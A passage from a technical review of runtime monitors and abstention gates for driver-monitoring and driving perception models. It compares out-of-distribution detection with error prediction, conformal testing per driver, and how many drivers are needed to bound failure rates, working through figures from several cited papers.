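Abstention alone cannot reduce the total, because it doesn't correct wrong labels, but it can increase the total by rejecting correct "high" labels. The total was between 17.9% and 21.5% in the three runs that used only abstention, and 14.3% in the remaining run, which also used the slow model on 4% of windows.

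The benefit therefore depends on what happens after the system abstains. If the fallback protects the driver in a share s of those cases, the share of high-demand windows left without protection is

5.3% + 12.7% × (1 − s).

With a perfect fallback, this is 5.3%. If the fallback works half the time, it is about 12%. If drivers always ignore the fallback, it is 18.0%, slightly worse than having no gate. The gate does as well as no gate when the fallback works about 5% of the time, so even a weak fallback could reduce the danger.

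Needless interventions are a bigger obstacle. In the run shown above, the system abstained on 187 of the 466 low-demand windows (40%), and each abstention would trigger an intervention. Qiu and colleagues leave a fuller measurement of this burden to future work.

The coverage of 84% also depends on the unusual mix of labels in the test data, where 89% of windows are high-demand. If only 10% of windows in ordinary driving were high-demand, and the gate rejected the same share of each kind as before, it would abstain on 37% of all windows and coverage would fall to 63%. A driver who got a warning in more than a third of windows would probably start to ignore it, which would lower s.

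### A confusion matrix from another gate

The paper also contains a confusion matrix, a table of true and predicted labels, which its caption attributes to the learned gate:

| True demand | Rule | Accepted as low | Accepted as high | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept everything | 463 | 3 | 0 |
| Low | Gate in the matrix | 288 | 131 | 47 |
| High | Accept everything | 658 | 3,130 | 0 |
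| High | Gate in the matrix | 273 | 3,370 | 145 |

These counts match what Qiu and colleagues call the "current-evidence gate", not the gate with 84% coverage. They give a coverage of 95.5%, an unsafe false-negative rate of 7.2% and a balanced accuracy of 0.806, exactly the values the paper reports for the current-evidence gate. Qiu and colleagues use this gate as a baseline for their experiments with future predictions.

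The matrix gate labelled 131 of the 466 low-demand windows as high, compared with 3 for the student alone. The number of correct "high" labels also rose by 240. Abstention cannot explain either increase, because it removes labels without changing them. Unsafe false negatives fell by 385, but only 145 high-demand windows ended in abstention. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changed labels, although the caption's explanation is that the gate moved unsafe false negatives into abstentions.

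Neither the paper nor its supplement explains the change. The system may have replaced some of the student's labels with the slow model's. The slow model labelled 90% of low-demand windows as high, so its labels would produce both increases. The run that queried the slow model, on about 172 windows, supports this explanation. Its results imply that it labelled about 54 low-demand windows as high, compared with 3 in the run that only abstained.

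If replacement was the cause, the gate in the matrix must have used the slow model on at least 368 windows, which would raise the average response time to about three-quarters of a second. The gate may instead have used a differently trained student.

Although the gate in the matrix has 95% coverage and the other run has 84%, the two would disturb drivers about equally often if both "high" labels and abstentions triggered an intervention. The gate in the matrix would intervene in 178 of the 466 low-demand windows, and the other in 190.

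### Scenarios, body signals and drifting thresholds

The student may have learned to recognise scenarios instead of drivers' states. A simple baseline given only each window's scenario did almost as well as the student, with a balanced accuracy of 0.909 against 0.910 and a Macro-F1 of 0.737 against 0.744. Combining the two raised these figures to 0.924 and 0.780, so the student adds some information. But a car on a public road has no scenario label, and what the student learned about these scenarios may not apply there.

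When Qiu and colleagues left one scenario at a time out of training, balanced accuracy was 0.750 and Macro-F1 was 0.434. They treat this as a stress test because some scenarios contain only one of the two labels.

The body signals also helped less with safety than with the overall scores. Adding them to the video raised balanced accuracy from 0.746 to 0.910, but this gain came entirely from the low-demand windows, where errors fell from 157 to 3. Unsafe false negatives rose slightly, from 646 to 658, because the signals corrected 228 and introduced 240.

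With another version of the student, replacing the body signals with zeros at test time reduced unsafe false negatives from 15.2% to 8.4% without any abstention. Giving it signals from the wrong windows barely changed the results, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't depend on exact timing between the video and the signals. A developer should probably fix how the student uses these signals before relying on a gate to catch its mistakes.

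Performance also varied between people and scenarios. The hardest combinations were participant 10 in the anger scenario, participant 16 in the sadness scenario and participant 9 in the fear scenario. Qiu and colleagues found that the student's confidence was reasonably accurate overall but much less accurate for the hardest groups. They don't give separate error rates for these three combinations. Their "worst-group" figure for the current-evidence gate is a weighted average of 7.1%, slightly below the gate's overall rate of 7.2%, so it can't be the error rate of the worst group.

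Qiu and colleagues also chose thresholds for a fixed level of risk on validation data, but the risk drifted when they applied those thresholds to the test data. Across four versions of the gate, unsafe false negatives on the test data ranged from 3.6% to 5.3%, and coverage from 89% to 92%. The paper doesn't report the intended risk, so the size of the drift is unclear. Choosing a separate threshold for each scenario did not help.

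These results are not clear evidence of population shift, because each difficult group combines a person with a scenario and the errors can't be traced to one or the other. The paper also doesn't report whether the test participants were absent from the training data.

Qiu and colleagues added a "world model", which estimates how the driver's features will change over the next few windows and how likely the student is to make a mistake. In one comparison, this lowered unsafe false negatives from 7.2% to 5.1%, but the total of missed and abstained high-demand windows rose from 11.0% to 11.4%. The benefit therefore again depends on what the fallback does when the monitor abstains.

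### TriDrive's alert rates on new drivers

Threshold drift also appeared in recordings of everyday driving. *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes TriDrive, which uses the driver's behaviour and the state of the car and the road to decide whether to warn the driver. For example, it can warn a driver who looks down as the gap to the car ahead closes, but stay silent when the driver does so at a red light.

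The warning model uses 77 measurements of the current situation and recent behaviour. It learned from 979 moments that people had labelled according to whether a warning was justified. It doesn't abstain when it is uncertain, but if its inputs are outdated, the driver monitor of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, takes over the warnings. This keeps some monitoring in place, which a message that monitoring is unavailable would not do.

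To compare alert rates, the researchers set thresholds on data from 17 validation drivers so that each system would give 20 alerts an hour. They then applied the same thresholds to 49 test drivers. The last column combines manual and assisted driving, weighted by their hours in the test (28.5 and 25.1, respectively).

| System | Alerts per hour, manual driving | Assisted driving | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
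| Current situation plus forecasts | 9.4 | 14.1 | 11.6 |
| Current situation only (the version used on the road) | 13.7 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Baseline trained to imitate openpilot's warnings | 17.7 | 24.8 | 21.0 |

In manual driving, all three systems gave fewer alerts than intended, and the one with forecasts gave fewer than half the intended number. The paper doesn't say whether the target of 20 applied to each kind of driving or to both together. If it covered both together, the openpilot-based system came very close to its target, and only the other two missed theirs by much.

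The validation and test sets contain different people, but this alone doesn't establish a population shift. Wang and colleagues don't compare the groups' ages, experience, cars, roads or driving conditions, and they don't explain why the alert rates differ. The test drivers may have been more attentive, in which case fewer alerts would be correct. The cameras may also have had a worse view of them, or the roads may have been quieter, since TriDrive's warnings depend on traffic.

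Chance could also explain much of the difference. Suppose that alert rates vary between drivers with a standard deviation of 20 an hour, as large as the target itself, and that everyone drives for the same time. The difference between the averages of 17 and 49 drivers from the same population would then have a standard deviation of

20 × √(1/17 + 1/49) ≈ 5.6 alerts an hour.

A drop from 20 to 13.7 would be unremarkable, and even a drop to 9.4 would be less than two standard deviations. Wang and colleagues don't report the real variation between drivers, which may be smaller or larger.

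The alert rates also don't show whether the system was more or less accurate on the new drivers. From 299 clips of the test recordings that raters judged, Wang and colleagues estimate that the version used on the road gave 8.6 unjustified alerts an hour in manual driving (95% interval 1.4 to 21.8). It caught an estimated 9% of the events that the raters identified (95% interval 0% to 42%). There are no matching estimates for the validation drivers to compare with these.

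In a separate road study, fourteen people drove with both TriDrive and openpilot's own monitor, without knowing which was which. On a seven-point scale, they rated TriDrive's warnings 1.8 points more appropriate than openpilot's but 1.2 points more annoying, and some complained that the warnings were frequent or loud. A gate that triggers a warning each time it abstains would probably add to the annoyance.

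## When unusual inputs and wrong outputs do not coincide

Even a detector that recognised every unusual frame would let through some errors on familiar frames and discard some correct predictions on unusual ones.

Suppose a monitor processes 1,000 frames, of which 200 are unusual. It misclassifies 20% of the unusual frames and 10% of the familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector rejects exactly the 200 unusual frames.

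| | Unusual frames (rejected) | Familiar frames (accepted) | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Correct predictions | 160 | 720 | 880 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The detector removes 40 of the 120 errors and rejects 160 correct predictions. Coverage falls to 80%, while the error rate among accepted frames falls only from 12% to 10%. Rejecting 200 frames at random would remove 24 errors on average, so detecting novelty perfectly removes only 16 more. A perfect error detector would reject only the 120 frames with wrong predictions.

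The result depends on how much harder the unusual frames are to classify. If the monitor misclassified 90% of them, the same detector would remove 180 of 260 errors and reject only 20 correct predictions.

### Judging monitors by the errors they remove

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a runtime monitor, a component that rejects unsafe predictions while a system is running, by the wrong predictions it rejects. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

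D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. Finding the inputs outside this set is what they call out-of-model-scope detection. The scope belongs to one particular model, so retraining the model changes it. Whether an input counts as OOD depends only on the task and the training data.

They also object that OOD has no clear boundary. When they moderately brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles, a network's accuracy fell by about 13%, but the network still classified more than 80% of them correctly. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether those photographs are OOD, but anyone with the correct labels could identify the wrong predictions.

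Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector to find out how much safety novelty detection could offer at best. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unusual images: three with new classes; three with changed brightness, blur or pixelation; and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations designed to make a network fail. Using two networks with each pairing gave 54 tests.

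Every prediction on a new class is wrong, so new classes should suit a novelty detector best. Even with new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the errors in the median test, because the networks also misclassified familiar images. In the other types of test, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

The 93% depends on the mix of test images. If half of them showed new classes, it would correspond to an error rate of about 7.5% on familiar images. With the same error rate and only 1% of images from new classes, a perfect detector would catch about 12% of the errors:

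0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.075) ≈ 0.12.

New activities probably make up a small share of driving, so the lower figure may be closer to what a carmaker would see.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability, and found that they ranked differently at detecting OOD images than at catching errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training embeddings and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore miss errors that another monitor would catch.

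They also suggest leaving misclassified training images out of the reference set. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the embeddings of such images were often outliers that stretched the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision. In a driver monitor, this could remove most frames of a driver whom the model often misclassifies. The gate would then abstain for her more often, which is safer than accepting wrong predictions but leaves her with less monitoring.

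*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly objects that researchers say they want to catch a classifier's failures but test detectors on an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Why the best rules differ

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) explains the conflict by comparing the best possible rule for each task. To catch errors, a monitor should reject an input when the probability of its most likely class,

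max P(y|x) over all classes y,

is low. To catch OOD inputs, it should reject when the density ratio

p(x|in) / p(x|out)

is low, meaning that the input is more typical of outside data than of familiar data.

Half-closed eyes may be common enough in the calibration data for the density rule to accept them, but even a good model can't distinguish drowsiness from a blink in one frame. Conversely, an image of a driver in a carnival mask with a phone at her ear is unusual, but its label is obvious. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* also reports that OOD methods often make misclassified familiar inputs harder to detect.

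The two tasks still overlap in practice. Every detector tested in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) separated unusual images more easily from correctly classified familiar images than from misclassified ones. Misclassified familiar images are therefore more likely to trigger false alarms. In the 1,000-frame example, a real detector might flag some of the 80 misclassified familiar frames that a perfect novelty detector would accept.

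### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Safety engineers still have a good reason to reject unusual inputs, because a novelty check needs only the input and the reference data. To detect that the prediction "awake" is wrong, a car would need the driver's true state, which is what the monitor estimates. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call the definition of model scope "purely theoretical" for this reason in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. A monitor that predicts errors, such as the learned driver gate in the previous section, has to learn from errors that people labelled for earlier drivers.

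*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) bases its argument on evidence. The makers of a safety-critical system usually write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system is acceptably safe. The safety case applies to a stated set of operating conditions, called the operational design domain, and the makers cannot assume that their guarantees hold outside it.

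On this view, the system abstains for an unfamiliar driver because no test has shown how often such predictions are right, though the rejected prediction may be correct. Rejecting 160 correct predictions in the example looks wasteful only because the example gives the error rate on unusual frames. A carmaker that had never tested such frames wouldn't know whether the rate was 20% or 90%.

Hodge and colleagues illustrate the limits of this approach with traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because of how its developers trained it. Comparing inputs with the training data could reveal the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it offers little protection when the model has badly learned a sign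 that resembles the training data.

The argument also assumes that the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, dispute this for detectors built on a classifier's embeddings or confidence. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, because training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. In other tests, keeping only the embedding directions most useful for detecting a given set of unusual images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them before knowing the shift.

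When a gate accepts an unfamiliar driver, the carmaker has no test result for that driver and no warning that one is missing. But a gate that rejected everyone who differed from the calibration population in any way would reject every new customer. As a compromise, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes defining OOD by how well models from a given training setup perform on an input. This definition ties OOD to reliability, but checking whether an input meets it still requires labels.

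### What predicts failures in two driving systems

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared novelty scores directly with monitors trained to predict failures. They tested two systems that look at the road, not the driver, and three kinds of monitor:

- **Density-based novelty.** This monitor compresses the system's internal features, fits a Gaussian mixture to those of the training frames, and gives a high score to frames where the density is low. It doesn't use failure labels to compute the score.
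- **Supervised monitoring of internal features.** A small neural network learns from labelled examples which features precede failures.
- **Output-only monitoring.** A similar network learns from what the system produces, such as a map or a planned path, without access to its internal features.

Their AUROC compares failures with successes instead of unusual frames with ordinary ones, so it measures error detection. They also report average precision, which summarises the share of flagged frames that are failures across thresholds. A random score has an average precision equal to the share of failures in the data.

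The first system, LaneSegNet, maps nearby lanes from seven camera images. Advani and colleagues matched its lanes to the real ones and counted a frame as a failure if the matched lines were more than 0.5 metres apart on average. The table covers 4,439 frames. "Top-down features" are the system's internal representation of the scene seen from above.

| Kind of monitor | Information | AUROC | Average precision |
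|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | All camera features | 0.636 | 0.545 |
| Novelty | Camera features, road area only | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| Novelty | Top-down features | 0.729 | 0.666 |
| Supervised | Camera features, road area only | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| Supervised | Top-down features | 0.773 | 0.746 |
| Supervised | Camera and top-down features | 0.780 | 0.761 |
| Output-only | Predicted lanes | 0.809 | 0.787 |
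| Output-only | Summary of predicted lanes | 0.825 | 0.792 |
| Supervised | Summary of lanes plus internal features | 0.811 | 0.782 |

Novelty was clearly related to failure here. The best novelty monitor flagged 16% of frames, and the average error on the rest was 0.47 metres, compared with 0.50 on all frames. But supervised monitors predicted failures better from the same features, and monitors that used only a summary of the finished map did better still. That summary included confidence, lane length, curvature and whether lanes duplicated each other. Duplicate lanes suggest an error even when the scene is familiar.

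Adding internal features to the output summary changed AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.008. Advani and colleagues also tried averaging over five training runs and combining the scores instead of the features. Both gave gains of less than 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero.

The second system, VAD, plans the car's path for the next three seconds. Advani and colleagues tested whether novelty scores could detect one kind of failure, a path that averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's or caused a collision that the human driver's path avoided. These failures occurred in 31.4% of 5,119 frames. AUROC was 0.500 with camera features and 0.526 with top-down features, so the novelty scores were little or no better than guessing. Their average precision was 0.312 and 0.320, close to the 0.314 expected from guessing.

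The supervised and output-only monitors did much better on this failure and most of the others. The output-only monitor also received the car's own motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". Each cell gives AUROC, then average precision.

| Failure | Internal planning features | Planned path, motion and command | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path over 2 m off, or new collision | 0.844; 0.712 | 0.900; 0.839 | 0.890; 0.823 |
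| Path over 2 m off | 0.868; 0.724 | 0.924; 0.855 | 0.917; 0.839 |
| Over 1 m off to the side | 0.875; 0.763 | 0.909; 0.827 | 0.903; 0.819 |
| Final direction over 10° off | 0.910; 0.622 | 0.922; 0.691 | 0.925; 0.685 |
| Under 1 m from a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705; 0.226 | 0.703; 0.229 | not reported |
| New contact with the road boundary | 0.780; 0.365 | 0.818; 0.454 | 0.802; 0.422 |

A set of 1,000 frames with the first kind of failure would include about 314 failures. Rejecting the 200 frames that the output-only monitor rates riskiest would remove about 177 failures and 23 good plans. Rejecting 200 frames by camera novelty, which has an AUROC of 0.500, would remove about 63 failures, roughly as many as rejecting frames at random.

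This failure is defined partly by the planned path, which must be far from the human driver's, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the path predicts it. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two failures, whose labels depend on other road users and road boundaries that the output-only monitor doesn't receive as input. The internal features still gave no clear advantage, though all the monitors predicted these failures less well.

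High scores can also come from recognising difficult situations. Errors in the final direction are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.795. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. A driver-monitoring gate could similarly score well by learning that the driver monitor makes more errors at night, even if it cannot tell which night-time predictions are wrong.

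The test frames came from the same collections as the training frames, so the audit doesn't show how well novelty scores would work in a new country. It also doesn't show that internal features are useless, since the monitors were small and the audit covered only two systems. A driver monitor usually outputs a short list of class probabilities, which holds much less information than a lane map, so the driver monitor's internal features might add more.

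### Predicting when a detector misses people

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, describe a gate (KGFP) for YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images. The gate tries to reject images in which YOLOv8 has missed at least one person. It works in four steps:

1. Take YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects.
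2. Run the same image through DINO, a general-purpose vision model.
3. Combine the two sets of features with trained layers, and turn each side into a vector of 64 numbers.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and reject the image if it is too low.

Both large networks stay fixed, and only the layers between them learn, from photographs labelled "safe" if YOLOv8 found every person and "unsafe" otherwise. Training pushes the vectors together for safe images and apart for unsafe ones. The idea is that an unfamiliar image should also tend to produce vectors that point in different directions, because two random vectors in 64 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

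Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the gate wrongly rejected 5% of safe images in a validation set. On ordinary photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all people, and 84.5% of the people in images the gate accepted. The researchers then used the same threshold on six image collections with a different appearance.

| Images | No gate | Nearest-neighbour gate | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|
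| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Average of all six changed collections | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the nearest-neighbour gate barely separated safe images from unsafe ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.93 for KGFP. This fits Guérin and colleagues' argument, because images in which YOLOv8 misses someone need not look unusual. But the comparison isn't equal, because KGFP learned from labelled failures while the gate was fitted only to safe images. When also trained on labels, a simpler network using only DINO's features reached 69.1%, and an ordinary classifier using both sets of features in place of the cosine reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the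 features and training on failures, not from using the cosine.

The results on changed images support the safety engineers. The paper's conclusion states 85% recall on both familiar and new kinds of images, but its results average 34.2% on the new kinds. In the cartoons that KGFP accepted as safe, YOLOv8 missed four out of five people. KGFP's average AUROC on these collections was still 0.80, so it ranked the images fairly well. The threshold set on ordinary photographs was apparently too lenient for the new images, and a carmaker could face the same problem with new drivers.

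Interpreting the 84.5% also requires the share of images that the gate accepted, which Zimmermann and colleagues don't report. Suppose YOLOv8 finds five of the ten people in one image and the only person in another. Recall is 6 out of 11, or 55%. If the gate rejects the crowded image, recall on accepted images rises to 100%, even though YOLOv8 hasn't found any more people.

### Three types of runtime monitor

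Dario and colleagues argue that part of the dispute comes from using one name for different jobs. They divide runtime monitors into three types:

| Type | What it checks | Example for a driver monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain monitor | whether conditions are those the system was designed for, usually by fixed rules | whether dark glasses block the infrared light |
| OOD monitor | whether the input resembles the training data, without using the monitored model | whether the frame's brightness is within the usual range |
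| Model-scope monitor | whether the model's internal features or outputs suggest an error | whether the predicted activity changes implausibly from frame to frame |

This definition of OOD monitoring is narrower than the usual one. Dario and colleagues would class an embedding-distance gate on the driver monitor's own network as a model-scope monitor, and so would test it on wrong predictions. The same gate on a separate encoder would count as an OOD monitor because it examines the image independently of the model.

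Researchers tried three monitors, each of a different type, on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against fixed limits. The OOD monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The model-scope monitor drew boxes around the network's internal values for correct detections, as Outside-the-Box does.

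Dario and colleagues measured three shares of all images: errors that the monitor rejects (safety gain), errors that it accepts (residual hazard) and correct predictions that it rejects (availability cost). In the invented example of 1,000 driver frames, these shares are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. The next table gives their runway results per 1,000 images, with the last column calculated from the others.

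| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed nearly half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the types of monitor complement each other. But the monitors rejected 408 of every 1,000 images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed about 82 errors, only 15 fewer than the monitors did. Errors made up 38% of the images rejected by the model-scope monitor, compared with about 22% for each of the others.

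The order reversed when the researchers damaged the images. With mild random noise, the network was wrong on 319 images in 1,000. The OOD monitor rejected all 319, along with 679 of the 681 correct predictions, while the model-scope monitor rejected only 39 of the errors. Dario and colleagues accept the loss of correct predictions in rare conditions, but conclude that the monitors currently reject too many of them for use in safety-critical systems.

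*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) combines the two aims differently, by giving each input a novelty score and a confidence score and accepting a prediction only if both pass their own thresholds. Adding the novelty score helped with images very unlike the training data but made little difference with similar ones. Images of new drivers in the same seat are probably closer to the second kind. One of the paper's main measures also uses the test labels to choose the best pair of thresholds, so two scores cannot do worse than one on that measure.

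When the driver population changes, the three types separate decisions that a single novelty score obscures. If a carmaker specifies that its monitor works for every licensed driver, a 75-year-old is inside the operating domain, and a rule that checks this domain should not reject her. She may still be OOD if nobody over 60 took part in training or calibration. Whether the monitor misjudges her drowsiness is a question of model scope, and the carmaker needs labelled recordings of older drivers to answer it.

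## Testing by driver and recalibrating for new drivers

Labelled recordings must include enough different older drivers to show how well a monitor works for that group. An hour of video of one driver at 20 frames a second contains 72,000 frames, but they all show the same face, glasses and way of sitting. If the monitor mistakes the driver's narrow eyes for closed eyes in the first frame, it will probably do so in most of the others.

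### Counting drivers instead of frames

The amount of repetition depends on ρ, the correlation between errors in two frames of the same driver. With k drivers and m frames from each, the measured error rate is about as precise as one from

k × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. If ρ is 0.3, then 14 drivers with 1,000 frames each are worth about 47 independent frames. Recording 10,000 frames of each driver adds almost nothing, because the total can't exceed k/ρ, which is also about 47.

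Ignoring the repetition makes weak evidence look strong. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, analysed road recordings from laser scanners (LiDAR). When they treated every frame as independent, 168 of their 240 tests gave a definite result, but only 5 did when they treated each continuous recording as one unit. Even the second count may be too high, because some of the recordings come from the same drive and so share a vehicle, day and weather.

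### A p-value for each driver

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new score is compared with the scores of a calibration group. It requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but the scores of frames from a few calibration drivers and a new driver are not, because frames of the same person have similar scores.

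To test drivers instead of frames, a developer can again score each driver by the share of frames that an embedding-distance gate flags, for instance in the first hour. If the n calibration drivers have scores s_1 to s_n and the new driver has score s, then

p = (1 + the number of calibration drivers with s_i ≥ s) / (n + 1).

Suppose the gate flags between 1% and 20% of the frames of each of nine calibration drivers, and 12% of a new driver's frames. If only one of the nine had 12% or more of their frames flagged, the new driver's p-value is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. If the new driver comes from the same population as the calibration drivers, the chance of a p-value at or below any level α is at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores.

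With n calibration drivers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With six, it is 1/7, or 0.143, even if the gate flags every frame from the new driver and none from the six. A test at the 5% level needs 19 calibration drivers, as in the earlier rule for whole trips, and a test at the 1% level needs 99.

Calibrating on frames instead of drivers does not remove this limit if the scores depend only on who is driving. Six drivers with 1,000 frames each would allow a p-value as low as 1/6,001, but a new driver from the same population has a one-in-seven chance of scoring higher than all six. All of her frames would then get that p-value, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.02% would have an actual rate of 14%.

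As with a threshold set on frames, the false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration groups. With 99 drivers and a threshold set at their highest score, the expected false-alarm rate is 1%, but about one in twenty such groups would give a rate above 3%. The calibration and new scores must also come from comparable recordings. If the calibration scores come from an hour in a simulator and the new score from a month of commuting, a low p-value may reflect that difference.

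A low p-value doesn't mean that the population has changed or that the monitor is wrong about the driver. A test at the 1% level would flag about 100 of 10,000 customers from the calibration population.

### How many drivers rule out a failure rate

The number of drivers also limits what a carmaker can conclude about accuracy. It must first define failure for a whole driver, for example as missing more than a tenth of that person's drowsy episodes. If the failure rate in the population is f, the chance that n independently sampled drivers include no failures is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For 14 drivers, it is

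1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19.

A monitor that works for all 14 drivers in a test could still fail for up to 19% of the population. If it fails for one of the 14, that upper limit rises to about 30%.

RT-BENE, the blink dataset in the eye-state experiments, has 14 people and 107,350 frames. If the frames were independent and the monitor made no errors, the same formula would give a limit of about 0.003%. Patel and Jung use the formula in reverse to find the smallest number of independent units, which here are drivers:

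| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Drivers needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply to each population separately. A carmaker that wants to rule out a 5% failure rate among drivers over 75 needs 59 people over 75, sampled independently. Fifty-nine members of one retirement club would not be enough if they had similar habits and the same optician.

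### Testing a batch for drift

Testing inputs one at a time can miss a small shift that is clear across a batch. If a new population raises scores by half a standard deviation, a test of one score with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the change 13% of the time. The average of 64 independent scores has an eighth of the standard deviation of a single score, so a test of the average with the same false-alarm rate detects the change 99% of the time.

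In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) used aerial photographs to compare detectors that score single images with statistical tests on batches of images. A ResNet-18 classified 98.2% of images correctly in the collection it was trained on and 84.4% in a second one. The six single-image detectors had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77 for this change. At a threshold that classified 95% of one collection correctly, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. The statistical tests, run on batches of 16, 32 and 64 images, generally detected the change more often as the batch grew, and one test did well even with 16. The detection rate covers only shifted batches, so it doesn't show how often the tests would give false alarms.

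A batch test can show a carmaker that its customers differ from its calibration drivers, but it doesn't identify which predictions to withhold, and it can't run until the batch has been collected. To detect a population shift, the batch should consist of different drivers, because 64 frames of one person would mainly show that the person is new.

A small group can disappear in a batch drawn from the whole fleet. A common batch statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), appears in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* by Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026). It turns each embedding r into a set of features φ(r), averages them over a recent batch and a reference batch, and takes the squared distance between the averages:

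MMD² = ‖average of φ(r) over the recent batch − average of φ(r) over the reference batch‖².

If a new group supplies a share π of the recent batch and everyone else is unchanged, the average moves π of the way towards the new group's average. Apart from random variation, the squared distance is therefore π² of what it would be for the new group alone. With a 5% share, it is 400 times smaller.

Testing the group separately takes far fewer drivers than testing the fleet average. Suppose the group's scores are one standard deviation higher than everyone else's, and the carmaker wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% false-alarm rate. Testing the group by itself takes seven drivers, while testing the fleet average takes about 2,500, of whom about 125 belong to the group. Testing 20 groups separately requires a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but that raises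 the number only from seven to 14 drivers per group. To test groups separately, the carmaker would need to know which group each driver belongs to, for instance from a study with volunteers.

A drift test also can't reveal a group that was rare during calibration and is equally rare among customers. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) that such a test can correctly find no shift while the model has too little data on many valid cases. They adapt Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of categories seen exactly once to estimate the probability of meeting an unseen category. If 40 of 99 calibration drivers each have a combination of age band, eyewear and skin type that no one else in the group has, then about 40% (40/99) of future drivers will have a combination that is absent from the calibration group.

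The estimate depends heavily on how finely the developer divides the categories, and it requires independent samples. Pal and colleagues applied it to 1,533 windows of movement data from only two people, so their result for that dataset is weak evidence about a wider population.

### Reweighting for a new population

Developers can also use conformal methods to decide when a monitor should abstain. For each possible label, the developer computes a score for how badly the label fits the input, such as 1 minus the probability the monitor assigns to it. The calibration scores are computed for the correct label at one randomly chosen moment per driver. The system keeps every label whose conformal p-value is above 10%. If only "awake" or "drowsy" remains, the system accepts that label. Otherwise, it abstains.

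If the new driver is exchangeable with the calibration drivers, the set of remaining labels includes the correct one at least 90% of the time. Accepted predictions can be right less often than that. If the system abstains on half of all inputs by keeping both labels, those sets always include the correct label, so up to 20% of the accepted predictions can be wrong.

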